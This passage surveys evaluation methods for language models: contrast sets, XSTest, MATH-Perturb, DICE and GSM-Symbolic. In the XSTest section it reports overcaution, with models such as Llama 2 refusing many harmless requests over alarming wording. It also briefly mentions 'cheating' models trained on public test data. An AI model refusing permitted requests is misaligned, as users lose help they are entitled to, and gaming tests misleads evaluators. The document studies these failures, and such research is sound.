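That is a fair reason to stop testing typos but a weaker one to stop testing contrast sets, where the most accurate model on IMDb had one of the largest falls. Contrast sets were also used in only two of HELM's 16 scenarios, too few for their results to have much effect on any general correlation. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, with no new evaluations planned for the official leaderboards, so the original team will not correct this in a later version.

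*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) also uses the two contrast sets in its collection of benchmarks, which is meant to turn the EU's AI Act into technical tests. Its BoolQ test works differently from HELM's. The model sees the paragraph, the original question, the correct answer to that question and then the edited question, and the score is plain accuracy. The edited question always has the opposite answer, so a model could use a new shortcut and get everything right by reversing the answer it has just read, without looking at the paragraph.

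### How later models did

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) used Gardner's text datasets to test Flan-T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that Google had trained to follow instructions. They left out parsing, which the model could not do from a prompt, and added CondaQA, a newer dataset built on the same principle. Each prompt contained an instruction and eight worked examples.

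Consistency had improved a lot since 2020 on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb. Accuracy had gone up on nearly every dataset, but consistency had not kept pace with it on BoolQ and DROP. On every dataset except IMDb, consistency was still low and well below the model's accuracy on the original items. Some of that gap comes from the measure itself, because a model cannot get a whole set right more often than it gets the original item right.

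Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods that usually help with reasoning. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several such answers and taking the most common one raised it only on MC-TACO and MATRES. Two newer models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were on average less consistent than Flan-T5.

Results for a separate group of models fine-tuned for single tasks differed clearly between the two HELM datasets. The best score on the edited IMDb reviews was 95.7%, so the problem was more or less solved for film reviews. The best score on the BoolQ contrast set was 79.3%, about ten points below the same model's score on ordinary BoolQ questions.

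Even the favourable results need careful interpretation, because Flan-T5's developers had trained it on the ordinary training data of every dataset in the comparison except CondaQA. This gave it a large advantage over a model with no previous training on these tasks. All of these models are also old now. Current models would very probably score higher, but HELM has no scores for them because it dropped the test before they were developed.

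### The same design for refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), for which newer figures exist, applies the idea to a model's decision whether to help. It tests whether models refuse harmless requests because the wording resembles that of a dangerous one. It has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with a harmless second meaning, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Others ask about violence in a video game, about historical events or about the private details of fictional characters.

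A model that helps with every request would get a perfect score on the safe questions. To catch such models, the researchers slightly edited the safe questions to make 200 unsafe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Most unsafe questions are paired with one safe question, but in the discrimination and privacy types, one unsafe question is paired with two safe ones.

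The edit changes the correct response from helping to refusing. The correct answer is less specific than in a contrast set, because any helpful reply to the safe question is correct, as is any refusal of the unsafe one. Two of the researchers judged each reply by hand, and they agreed on at least 93.8% of replies for every model. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it combined refusing with helping, for instance by first objecting to "killing time" at the airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time.

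| Model (2023) | Safe questions: full + partial refusals (%) | Unsafe questions: full + partial refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2.0 | 97.5 + 2.0 |

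A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The table's results for safe and unsafe questions are misleading when read separately. Llama 2 with its original system prompt did best on the unsafe questions, while the unmoderated Mistral model did best on the safe ones but also helped with most of the unsafe ones. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral made it refuse more of both kinds.

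Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to individual words instead of the whole question. Llama 2 with its original prompt usually recognised that a question was about a video game but refused anyway, which is the obstinate error from the first section. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in such safe contexts and partially refused the other.

Current models now rarely make this mistake on XSTest's own questions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and found that they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest questions. These rates are so low that it is hard to tell the models apart. They also do not show on their own that the models distinguish safe from unsafe requests, because a model that never refused anything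 would score 0%.

*RefusalBench* (2026), a set of prompts about biological research, deals with that by subtracting a model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on prompts with potential for misuse. A model that refuses everything or nothing gets 0, and one that refuses every prompt with potential for misuse but no benign ones gets 1. By the same formula, counting only full refusals, the XSTest results above come to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for Llama 2 with its original prompt. To keep its groups of prompts comparable, the benchmark includes checks that they do not differ in length and that no technical term appears in only one of them, rather than relying on small edits.

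### Weak points of hand-written edits

The sets are small because people write them by hand. The BoolQ result comes from 70 contrast sets, so the 95% confidence interval around a consistency of 59.0% is roughly 47% to 71%. That is enough to show that the model often fails, but not to rank it against a model that scores 65%. In XSTest, a single question changes the rate for its type by four percentage points. If the recent refusal rates cover all 250 safe questions, the best of the six models refused six fewer questions than the worst.

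The edits also reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from rewritten ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The SVM scored 91.2% when trained and tested on rewrites but 80.0% when trained and tested on originals, presumably because workers reversed verdicts with obvious words such as "great" and "worst". The inference items showed little sign of such habits, since BERT told originals from rewrites barely more accurately than it would have by always guessing "rewritten".

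Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, object that small edits lead to simplistic changes whether people or programs make them. They had a language model write looser variations on film reviews, which sometimes worked better as training data than the edits written by people. The objection is serious for training, since a classifier can learn the editors' habits along with the task. It matters less for testing, because a model that has never seen the edits cannot exploit the way they were written, though the test can still be too easy if the editors keep to a few obvious kinds of change. Using specialists probably makes the edits harder, as the film reviews suggest, but it also means fewer writers, and one person wrote all 150 parsing edits.

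Public release is the most serious problem today. Gardner and colleagues advised publishing contrast sets with new datasets, so that nobody could tailor the contrast sets to the weaknesses of existing models. That made sense in 2020, when researchers trained a model on a designated training set and kept the test set apart. Developers now train models on much of the public web, where Gardner's sets have been available since 2020 and XSTest since 2023. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the general problem using deliberate "cheating" models, which were small versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 fine-tuned directly on HELM's public test data.

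A new contrast set is a good defence against leaks of the original dataset, because a model that has memorised the original items will tend to give the old answers to the edited ones and get them wrong. That protection is lost once the edits are public, since the model may have memorised both versions. Some of the progress on XSTest could come from memorisation, or from developers training models on this kind of question, and refusal rates cannot distinguish either from a real improvement. A failure on an old public set is still informative, because the model got the item wrong despite any earlier exposure. To learn something from a pass, testers have to write new edits, as experts have since done for mathematics problems, or keep some unpublished.

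## New numbers or a new method: how far the edit should reach

An edit to a mathematics problem can change only the answer, so that the old method still works with new numbers, or it can also make the old method fail. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of edit to the same problems and called the first kind simple and the second hard.

One of their problems asks for the range of a function, meaning all the values that y can take.

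| Version | Function | Method | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1) | Factor the top into (x + 1)(x + 2) and cancel, which leaves y = x + 2 | Every number except 1 |
| Simple edit | y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 2) | The same, which leaves y = x + 1 | Every number except −1 |
| Hard edit | y = (x² + 3x + 2)/x | Nothing cancels, so write y = x + 3 + 2/x and find where it turns | Every number except those between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2 |

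In the original, x cannot be −1, because the denominator would be 0, so y cannot be 1. (The paper's overview figure gives the first two answers as every number except −1 and every number except −2. Those are the values that x cannot take, so even careful writers can get a new answer wrong.)

GPT-4o followed the old steps on the hard edit. It simplified the formula, found that y grows without limit in both directions, ruled out x = 0 and answered "every number except 0". This is neither the old answer nor the new one, so the old-answer rate would not count it.

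Both edits change the correct answer, so both can test equivariance, but they catch different failures. A model that has memorised the answer fails the simple edit. A model that has memorised the steps passes the simple edit but fails the hard one if it still applies those steps.

### How the edits were written

The best models could already solve more than 90% of MATH, a dataset of problems from American high-school competitions, so Huang and colleagues used only the hardest of its five levels. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple and a hard edit for each problem. They changed as little of the wording as they could and made sure both new answers differed from the old one. Each writer checked their own edits, and a second person independently checked every new answer. After discarding the edits that failed these checks, the researchers had 279 problems,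 each in three versions.

They also rechecked every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the recorded answer, and found the recorded answer correct each time. This check could not catch a mistake that o1-mini and the writer had both made.

Most simple edits change only the numbers, which a program can also do from a template. The hard edits are more varied. Some raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large for anyone to try every case. Others loosen a condition or remove a symmetry that the original solution relied on. For example, one problem is to find the smallest possible number of handshakes at a party of 23 people if everyone shakes hands with at least two others. The answer is 23 × 2 / 2 = 23. The simple edit reduces the party to 5 people. The hard edit changes "two" to "three", so the old formula gives 34.5 handshakes. The answer is 35, but the solver has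 to work out that 35 is possible.

The hard edits are nearly as small as the simple ones. The researchers used each edited problem as a search query to find its original among all 279, and scored how high the original ranked, with 1 meaning that it always came first. The simple edits scored 0.995 and the hard edits 0.986.

The distinction between edits that only change the numbers and edits that require a new method is sometimes unclear. One problem asks for the shortest distance between a circle and a parabola. A solver can find the distance from the circle's centre to the parabola and subtract the radius. The hard edit enlarges the circle by changing one number in its equation. The same method still works and gives 0, because the circle now touches the parabola.

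### The round table

In another original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and 10 of those are consecutive, one for each possible middle person, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order. The problem is now to find the probability that the first presenter was sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and their two neighbours can present first and third in either order, which gives 20 successful cases. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

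Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly listed both conditions. It then wrote that they meant all three people must sit consecutively, and followed the old solution to get 1/12. But sitting consecutively is not enough, because the second presenter also has to be in the middle, which happens in only a third of the three people's possible orders.

In 20 repeated trials, the model answered correctly ten times, made this mistake about three times, and made other errors about seven times.

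### Scores in early 2025

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. They let the models write out their reasoning but not run code, because a short program that tries every case solves many of these problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
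| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Every model scored 5 to 32 percentage points lower on the hard edits than on the originals. The simple edits made much less difference and did not change o1-preview's score.

Simple edits exposed at least one model that had probably memorised problems. MetaMath 13B, a small model trained for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's public training set, but only 7.3% of their simple edits and 5.2% of the originals from the test set. A tester who used only hard edits would have seen a low score without learning that the model could not cope even with new numbers.

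### Did the models miss the edit, or was the problem too hard?

A hard edit requires a model to notice that something important has changed and then solve a harder problem. A model can notice the change and still fail to solve the problem. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that the hard versions therefore "confound difficulty with transformation type". The added difficulty is part of Huang and colleagues' definition of a hard edit, which must require harder problem-solving skills.

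Greater difficulty alone may well produce a fall of this size. *RIDE* (2025) describes a method for rewriting competition problems to make them harder. Models lost an average of 21.73% of their original scores on the rewritten problems, and even GPT-5's score fell. By the same measure, o1-mini lost 16.7% of its score on the hard edits.

Scores alone can't show whether a model missed the edit or found the new problem too hard, but the errors give some evidence that models missed the edit. One sign is how often a model gave the old answer, since a model that found the problem too hard would be unlikely to choose that answer often. Of o1-mini's 60 errors on hard edits, 9 were the old answer, compared with none of its 14 errors on simple edits. GPT-4o gave the old answer in 14 of its 169 errors on hard edits. These are only 3.2% and 5.0% of all 279 hard edits, but they leave out cases like GPT-4o's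 range problem, where the old method led to a new wrong answer.

Difficulty clearly doesn't explain the errors in at least one case, where o1-mini did the harder mathematics but answered the original request. The original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation. The hard edit changes the equation and asks only for the smallest such n, which is 10. In one trial, o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation, but gave both as its answer. It made this mistake in 5 of 20 trials and was right in the other 15.

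The researchers also tried to estimate how common such errors are. They excluded problems that a model had failed in all three versions, since those failures can't be used to measure the edit's effect. This left 56 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 115 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171. They then read 20 errors from each model and judged that memorised methods had caused 40% of those from o1-mini and 25% of those from Claude.

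If the 40% rate holds across all 56 of o1-mini's errors, memorised methods account for about 22 problems, or 8 percentage points of accuracy, which is about half of the 16-point fall. But the rate comes from a sample of only 20, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%, or 4 to 12 points of accuracy. Claude's interval, about 11% to 47%, overlaps a lot with o1-mini's, so these samples only weakly support the researchers' prediction that memorised methods will become the main weakness as models improve.

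Reading more solutions also could not show why a wrong solution resembles the old one. Someone who had never seen the original round-table problem might make the same natural mistake of simplifying the two conditions to "all three sit together". Huang and colleagues say that memorisation often occurs together with other errors, which makes it even harder to tell what caused a failure.

A control item would show whether the calculation was too hard. For the round table, it could read: "Mia, Leo and Tom take random seats at a round table with ten seats. What is the probability that Leo sits next to both of the others?" The calculation is the same and the answer is again 1/36, but the wording is much further from the original. MATH-Perturb has no items that test whether a model can carry out the new method in this way, since its simple edits test only the old method. Another solution is to write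 edits that make the problem easier.

### Showing the model the old solution

Huang and colleagues also gave the models the original problem and its solution as a worked example before asking the edited question. They expected the example to help with simple edits, where the model can copy the method, and to mislead some models on hard edits. For comparison, they tried a random example from the same area of mathematics. All scores in the table are percentages.

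| Model | Simple edit: no example → original as example | Hard edit: no example → original as example | Hard edit: random example | Hard problems gained / lost with the original as example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0 → 95.0 | 78.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 | 24 / 24 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 → 77.1 | 39.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 | 41 / 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 → 83.2 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 40.9 | 57 / 27 |

The last column shows how many hard problems each model solved only with the example and how many it solved only without it. The researchers take the second number as a sign that the example misled the model. For o1-mini, these losses offset all the gains from the example.

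That reading is probably too strong. A model that solves a problem half the time will often pass once and fail the next time, whatever example it sees. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, which is o1-mini's result. To measure the harm, the researchers would have needed to run each model twice without the example and count how many answers changed between runs.

The totals also show little harm from using the original as an example. Only 3 of the 18 models scored lower on hard edits with it than with no example, and none of them lost more than 2.2 points. For all three models in the table, the original was a better example than a random one. On balance the old solution helped, though it may still have caused errors in some individual solutions.

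### Later models on the same problems

Newer results for several open models show the same gap between simple and hard edits. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Seirênes* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters, solved 93.9% of the simple edits and 73.9% of the hard ones, close to o1-mini's performance a year earlier.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to invent misleading hints for mathematics problems and to solve the problems despite them. Its scores rose to 97.4% on simple edits and 79.1% on hard ones, so the gap narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.3 points. The training also raised the model's average on seven ordinary mathematics benchmarks by 10.2 points. The same confound therefore applies here, because the better score on hard edits could come from greater general ability.

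Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested larger models on the hard edits. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 77.8% and Kimi-K2 76.3%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because a model got credit if any of its 20 attempts was right. Munjal and colleagues also compared the scores with results on MATH-500, a different selection of MATH problems, instead of the 279 originals. The fall they report for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 95.2% to 77.8%, is therefore partly due to the choice of problems.

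Their results also depend heavily on the program that marks the answers. Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% on the hard edits with one marking program and 68.1% with another. When they checked some of the marking by hand, they found that one program had rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. The 28-point difference is larger than most of the drops that Huang and colleagues measured, so a tester should read a sample of the rejected answers before drawing conclusions about the edits.

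The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these. If all 279 hard versions are easy for a model, difficulty is unlikely to explain a failure, so a failure would be better evidence of a missed edit than it was in early 2025. A pass would be weaker evidence that the model noticed the edit, because the problems and their answers have been public since then.

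## Edits whose new answer is computed

A program can write new test items on demand if it never has to read its own text. This requires no experts, and there are no published answers to leak. The program starts from a record of facts or a formula, changes it, and produces both the text and the answer from the changed version. In the race example, the record would hold three names and three times. The program changes Ana's time from 50 minutes to 56, sorts the times, finds that Ben won, and writes the passage. Sorting three numbers takes no reading skill, so this avoids the circularity described earlier. The new answer is correct as long as the text matches the record.

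### A match report built from a list of goals

Schlegel and colleagues ruled out editing existing passages by program, because a program can't trace how a change affects the answer in a text it did not write. They generated their football reports from scratch instead:

1. The program picks a question type and works out what the report must contain. "Who scored the farthest goal?" needs at least two goals, and the edit has to go into the farther one, or the answer would stay the same.
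2. It invents the events. Player 4 scores from 26 metres and player 2 from 23 metres. Both answers now follow from the list: player 4 before the edit and player 2 after it.
3. It picks a sentence template for each event, with slots for the player, the verb and the distance, and one for the edit.
4. A grammar of 230 rules fills the slots. Some phrases depend on their position, so "After the kickoff" can appear only in the first sentence.
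5. The program writes the report once without the edit and once with it.

With 25 templates, the grammar can express an event in about 4.8 million ways. Each report has six sentences and mentions about eleven names and seven numbers on average, so it contains many possible wrong answers.

The edits come in six kinds, shown here on the verb "curled in":

| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Negated modal verb | couldn't curl in |
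| Adverb | almost curled in |
| Implicit negation | was prevented from curling in |
| Explicit negation | didn't succeed in curling in |
| Phrase that reverses the meaning | lacked the nerve to curl in |
| Negated form of a phrase that would keep the meaning | wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in |

The program also writes a third version, the control item, which leaves out the edited sentence. The original, edited and control versions form a triple. In the Daniel and Collins report, the correct answers are Daniel, Collins and Collins, in that order.

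### The DICE score

The models under test had learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and news articles, so they could fail on football reports for reasons unrelated to the edit. Schlegel and colleagues designed a score that leaves such failures out, and called it DICE, for Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation. Let B, I and C be the sets of triples in which the model correctly answers the original (baseline), the edited item (intervention) and the control item. Then

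DICE = |B ∩ I ∩ C| / |B ∩ C|

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 triples and gets both the original and the control right in 300 of them. If it also gets the edited item right in 60 of those 300, its DICE score is 60/300, or 20%. The score excludes the other 700 triples, all of which contrast consistency would count as failures.

The marking is also lenient. An answer counts as correct if it is short and contains the right words, so "from 26 metres" is accepted for "26 metres".

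DICE becomes unreliable when a model rarely gets both the original and the control right, because few triples are left to score. One older model scored 18, with a margin of error of 12 points either way. The score also can't establish that a model understood the question. The shortcut from the first section, picking the name next to the biggest number, correctly gives Daniel in the original and Collins in the control. It fails the edited version, so its DICE score is rightly 0, but its two correct answers did not come from understanding the question.

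### What the models of 2020 did with "almost"

Schlegel and colleagues trained twelve types of model on each of four standard reading-comprehension datasets and tested them on 4,200 triples. The average DICE score was 19%. The highest was 40%, from a large ALBERT model trained on DROP, the dataset of numerical questions. People answered 87% of a sample of 100 edited items correctly.

When a model got the original and the control right but the edited item wrong, it gave the old answer 82% of the time. Given the average score, models gave the old answer in roughly two thirds of the triples that counted. They mostly ignored the edit. If unfamiliar wording had caused the errors, the wrong answers would have been spread over the other names in the report.

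Average scores were highest for explicit negation, at 26%, and lowest for adverbs such as "almost", at 14%. They fell from 23% on reports with one edit to 16% on reports with three.

The models had seen these adverbs in training, where they appeared in 5% to 22% of passages, depending on the dataset. But of 647 training questions checked in which such an adverb stood close to the answer, only one had an answer that the adverb affected. In 4% of cases, the recorded answer was wrong because it ignored the adverb. Training therefore gave models very little incentive to take these adverbs into account, and occasionally rewarded ignoring them.

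Training on edited reports largely removed the problem. A small BERT model trained on 12,000 originals and their edited versions reached a DICE score of 98% on reports made from templates not used in training. It got 21% of the edited items wrong, but nearly always in triples where it also got the original or the control wrong.

These models are very old. In 2020, scores rose steadily with model size (rank correlation 0.93), so today's far larger models would probably do much better on the same reports.

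### Rewriting a sentence through its grammar

The football program can only edit reports that it wrote itself. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) edits sentences written by people, using a hand-built grammar of English that took more than twenty years to develop. The grammar turns a sentence into a formal description of who did what and when. LIT changes one part of the description, such as the tense, and the grammar turns the result back into sentences. If there are several, the language model GPT-2 picks the most natural one.

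Li and colleagues applied this to natural language inference. Their description covers a sentence's grammar but nothing about the world, so the program can't work out the new answer from it, and they used fixed rules instead. Adding "may" to the first sentence (the premise) changes the answer to "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving a car" does not. Putting the two sentences in different tenses also makes the answer neutral. The answer stays the same if both sentences are put into the passive or rephrased in the style of "It is Alice who is driving a car".

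The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, in percent, before and after training on transformed examples.

| Edit | Correct answer after the edit | Original items | Edited items | Edited items after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise in the future, second sentence in the past | Neutral | 93.2 | 5.4 | 99.1 |
| Premise in the past, second sentence in the future | Neutral | 91.6 | 42.0 | 99.6 |
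| "May" added to the premise | Neutral | 90.9 | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| Both sentences "It is Alice who …" | Unchanged | 91.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Both sentences passive | Unchanged | 95.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 |

The contrast between the first three rows and the last two suggests that the model tolerates rewording but misses changes of meaning. The figures are not fully reliable, though, because the rules for the new answers are sometimes wrong. For instance, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", despite the different tenses. Three experts checked 100 transformed pairs and agreed with only 76% of the changed answers, compared with 92% of the unchanged ones. But wrong labels at that rate can't explain an accuracy of 5.4%.

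They do cast doubt on the results after training. A model that agrees with the rules 99% of the time, when experts agree with them about 76% of the time, has probably learned the rules themselves. Every meaning-changing edit makes the answer "neutral", so the model only has to learn to give that answer when it sees "may" or a mismatch of tenses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may have memorised this pattern.

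### Fresh numbers in a word problem

Arithmetic gives a program a formula for the new answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used this to test whether models had memorised GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. In one problem, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls. How many balls are there? The researchers replaced the numbers with variables and recorded the formula:

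balls = total − blocks − animals − rings

The original numbers give 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. If the program draws a total of 150 toys, including 20 blocks, 15 animals and 10 rings, the answer is 105. Each template sets a range for every variable and conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. Names, foods and currencies vary too.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 problems and generated 50 versions of each. They used a program to check that each formula gave the original answer for the original numbers, and they read ten versions of every template. After testing 25 models, they reviewed any item that fewer than two models had solved.

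Changing the numbers in a question tests equivariance only weakly. Like the simple edits in MATH-Perturb, it detects memorised answers but not memorised methods. A model that has not memorised the answer has to use the numbers it is given, so it can pass even if it would overlook a word like "almost". A model may also fail only because it made an arithmetic error.

A better test in the same study adds a clause. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. In the next version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A model that overlooks the new clause gives the old answer of $31. A third version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the call costs $18. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models.

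| Model (2024 or earlier) | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 |

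The extra clauses lowered the small models' accuracy far more than new numbers did. They also make the calculation longer, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model missed the edit or that it failed at the harder calculation. The hard edits in MATH-Perturb have the same problem. Counting how often models answer $31 would help to tell the two causes apart.

### The dispute over the drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that every model did worse with new names and numbers, although in their own results o1-mini and both versions of Llama 3 8B did slightly or clearly better. They suspected that models copy reasoning steps from their training data. Their claim of a drop drew a lot of attention, but two later analyses found the evidence for it much weaker.

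The first objection is that the 100 original problems are a small sample. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%. Its 82.1% on the new versions is within that range. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) ran this kind of comparison for all 25 models. They found no significant difference for 21, a significant drop for three and a significant improvement for one. Taking one model from each family, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

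Two of those four significant results, for the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, look doubtful. Each base model has the same score and standard deviation on the new problems as its instruction-tuned version, although their scores on the original problems differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. Someone probably copied a row of results, in which case the base models' scores on the new problems are unknown.

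Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a solver who understands a problem would solve every version with different names, so any variation is a bad sign. They accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply supports the claim that models are less consistent than an ideal solver, but it doesn't show that models do worse on new versions than on the originals.

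The second analysis suits that question better because it compares each problem with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others. Eight of the 20 changed significantly. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so the effect is probably real for some models, but far from universal.

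The new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals. In the toy problem, the template's range for the total is 100 to 500, which excludes the original 62. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original numbers. If other templates are similar, harder arithmetic could account for most of this model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the two estimates differed by only 0.8 points.

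Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that models could handle the larger numbers. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step solution, that gap grows to about 2 points, much less than the model's 7.9-point drop. Długosz and colleagues found that the change was no longer significant for four of their eight models once they allowed for the size of the numbers. For two of the eight, Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

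Template builders can avoid most of this dispute by centring the ranges on the original numbers and comparing each problem with its own versions.

### Newer models

Długosz and colleagues tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Three studies suggest what has changed since:

- *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that all the later models it covers still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The comparison was with the whole GSM8K test set, however, so differences between the problems may explain part of the drop.
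- *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares solving the problems in words with writing a program to do the sums. The model tested did the arithmetic reliably without a program, and one of the program-writing methods coped worst with the changes. Arithmetic slips are therefore a less likely excuse for newer models than for those of 2024.
- *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of edits, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with most changes of format and wording. They did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to say that the question has no answer.

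The last result matters most for equivariance because it suggests that current models can still miss a change of meaning in a grade-school problem if the change makes the problem unsolvable. A template can easily produce such problems. If the child has 40 toys in total but the blocks, animals and rings add up to 48, the formula gives −8 balls, and the program can label the problem unsolvable.

### When the formula and the reader disagree

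A computed answer is reliable only if the record matches what a reader would take from the text. The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* shows how the two can differ, although it comes from an invariance test. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that was meant to leave the answer unchanged, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Even o1-preview dropped to 77.4%.

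*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never released, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 problems, and accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. In one that failed, three of a basketball player's shots were later found to be worth two points instead of three. On the 117 that passed, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

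The formula left out clauses that a sensible reader might use, so many of the supposed errors were reasonable answers. GPT-4o, one of the models from 2024, also recovered, which suggests that the original result had the same flaw, though nobody can check this without the original clauses. The two models that judged the clauses often disagreed (the second kept 36% of them), but the drop disappeared with either model's selection.

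### Stilted text, narrow subjects and new shortcuts

The football reports read a little less naturally than real ones. They scored 0.65 on an index of how well sentences connect, compared with 0.68 for American football reports from DROP. They were also more alike, with two reports sharing 22% of their words on average, compared with 16% for the DROP reports. These differences are small and the measures are rough. The original and edited reports are equally stilted, so awkward style is unlikely to explain why a model passes one and fails the other.

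The method's narrow scope is a greater limitation. Football goals and toy counts suit it because a few facts settle the answer. A program cannot list the facts that make a film review sarcastic. Even with a broad grammar of English, Li and colleagues could transform only about 20% of the sentence pairs in their two datasets, and the method probably failed most often on the more complicated sentences. A good score on such items therefore mostly supports claims about the same kinds of edit in the same kinds of text.

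Generated items can also contain new shortcuts in place of the ones the edit was meant to expose. Schlegel and colleagues checked for this by training a model on reports in which they had hidden every word except the possible answers. It still got 29% of the originals right, compared with 14% for guessing among answers of the right type. On the edited items it scored only 5%, presumably because "almost" was hidden. With the question hidden instead, a model got 28% of the edited items right, twice the score for guessing.

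The position of the edit is an even stronger clue to the answer. The edit always goes into the sentence that contains the old answer, so a model could learn to skip any sentence with "almost" or "couldn't" in it and get every edited item right. The trained BERT model's 98% score doesn't rule this out. The problem is easy to fix, since the program controls where the edit goes. In some reports it could put "almost" before a goal that is irrelevant to the question, so that the old answer stays correct and skipping the sentence doesn't help. The equivalent for Li and colleagues' sentence pairs would be to include some that remain contradictions or entailments after "may" is added.

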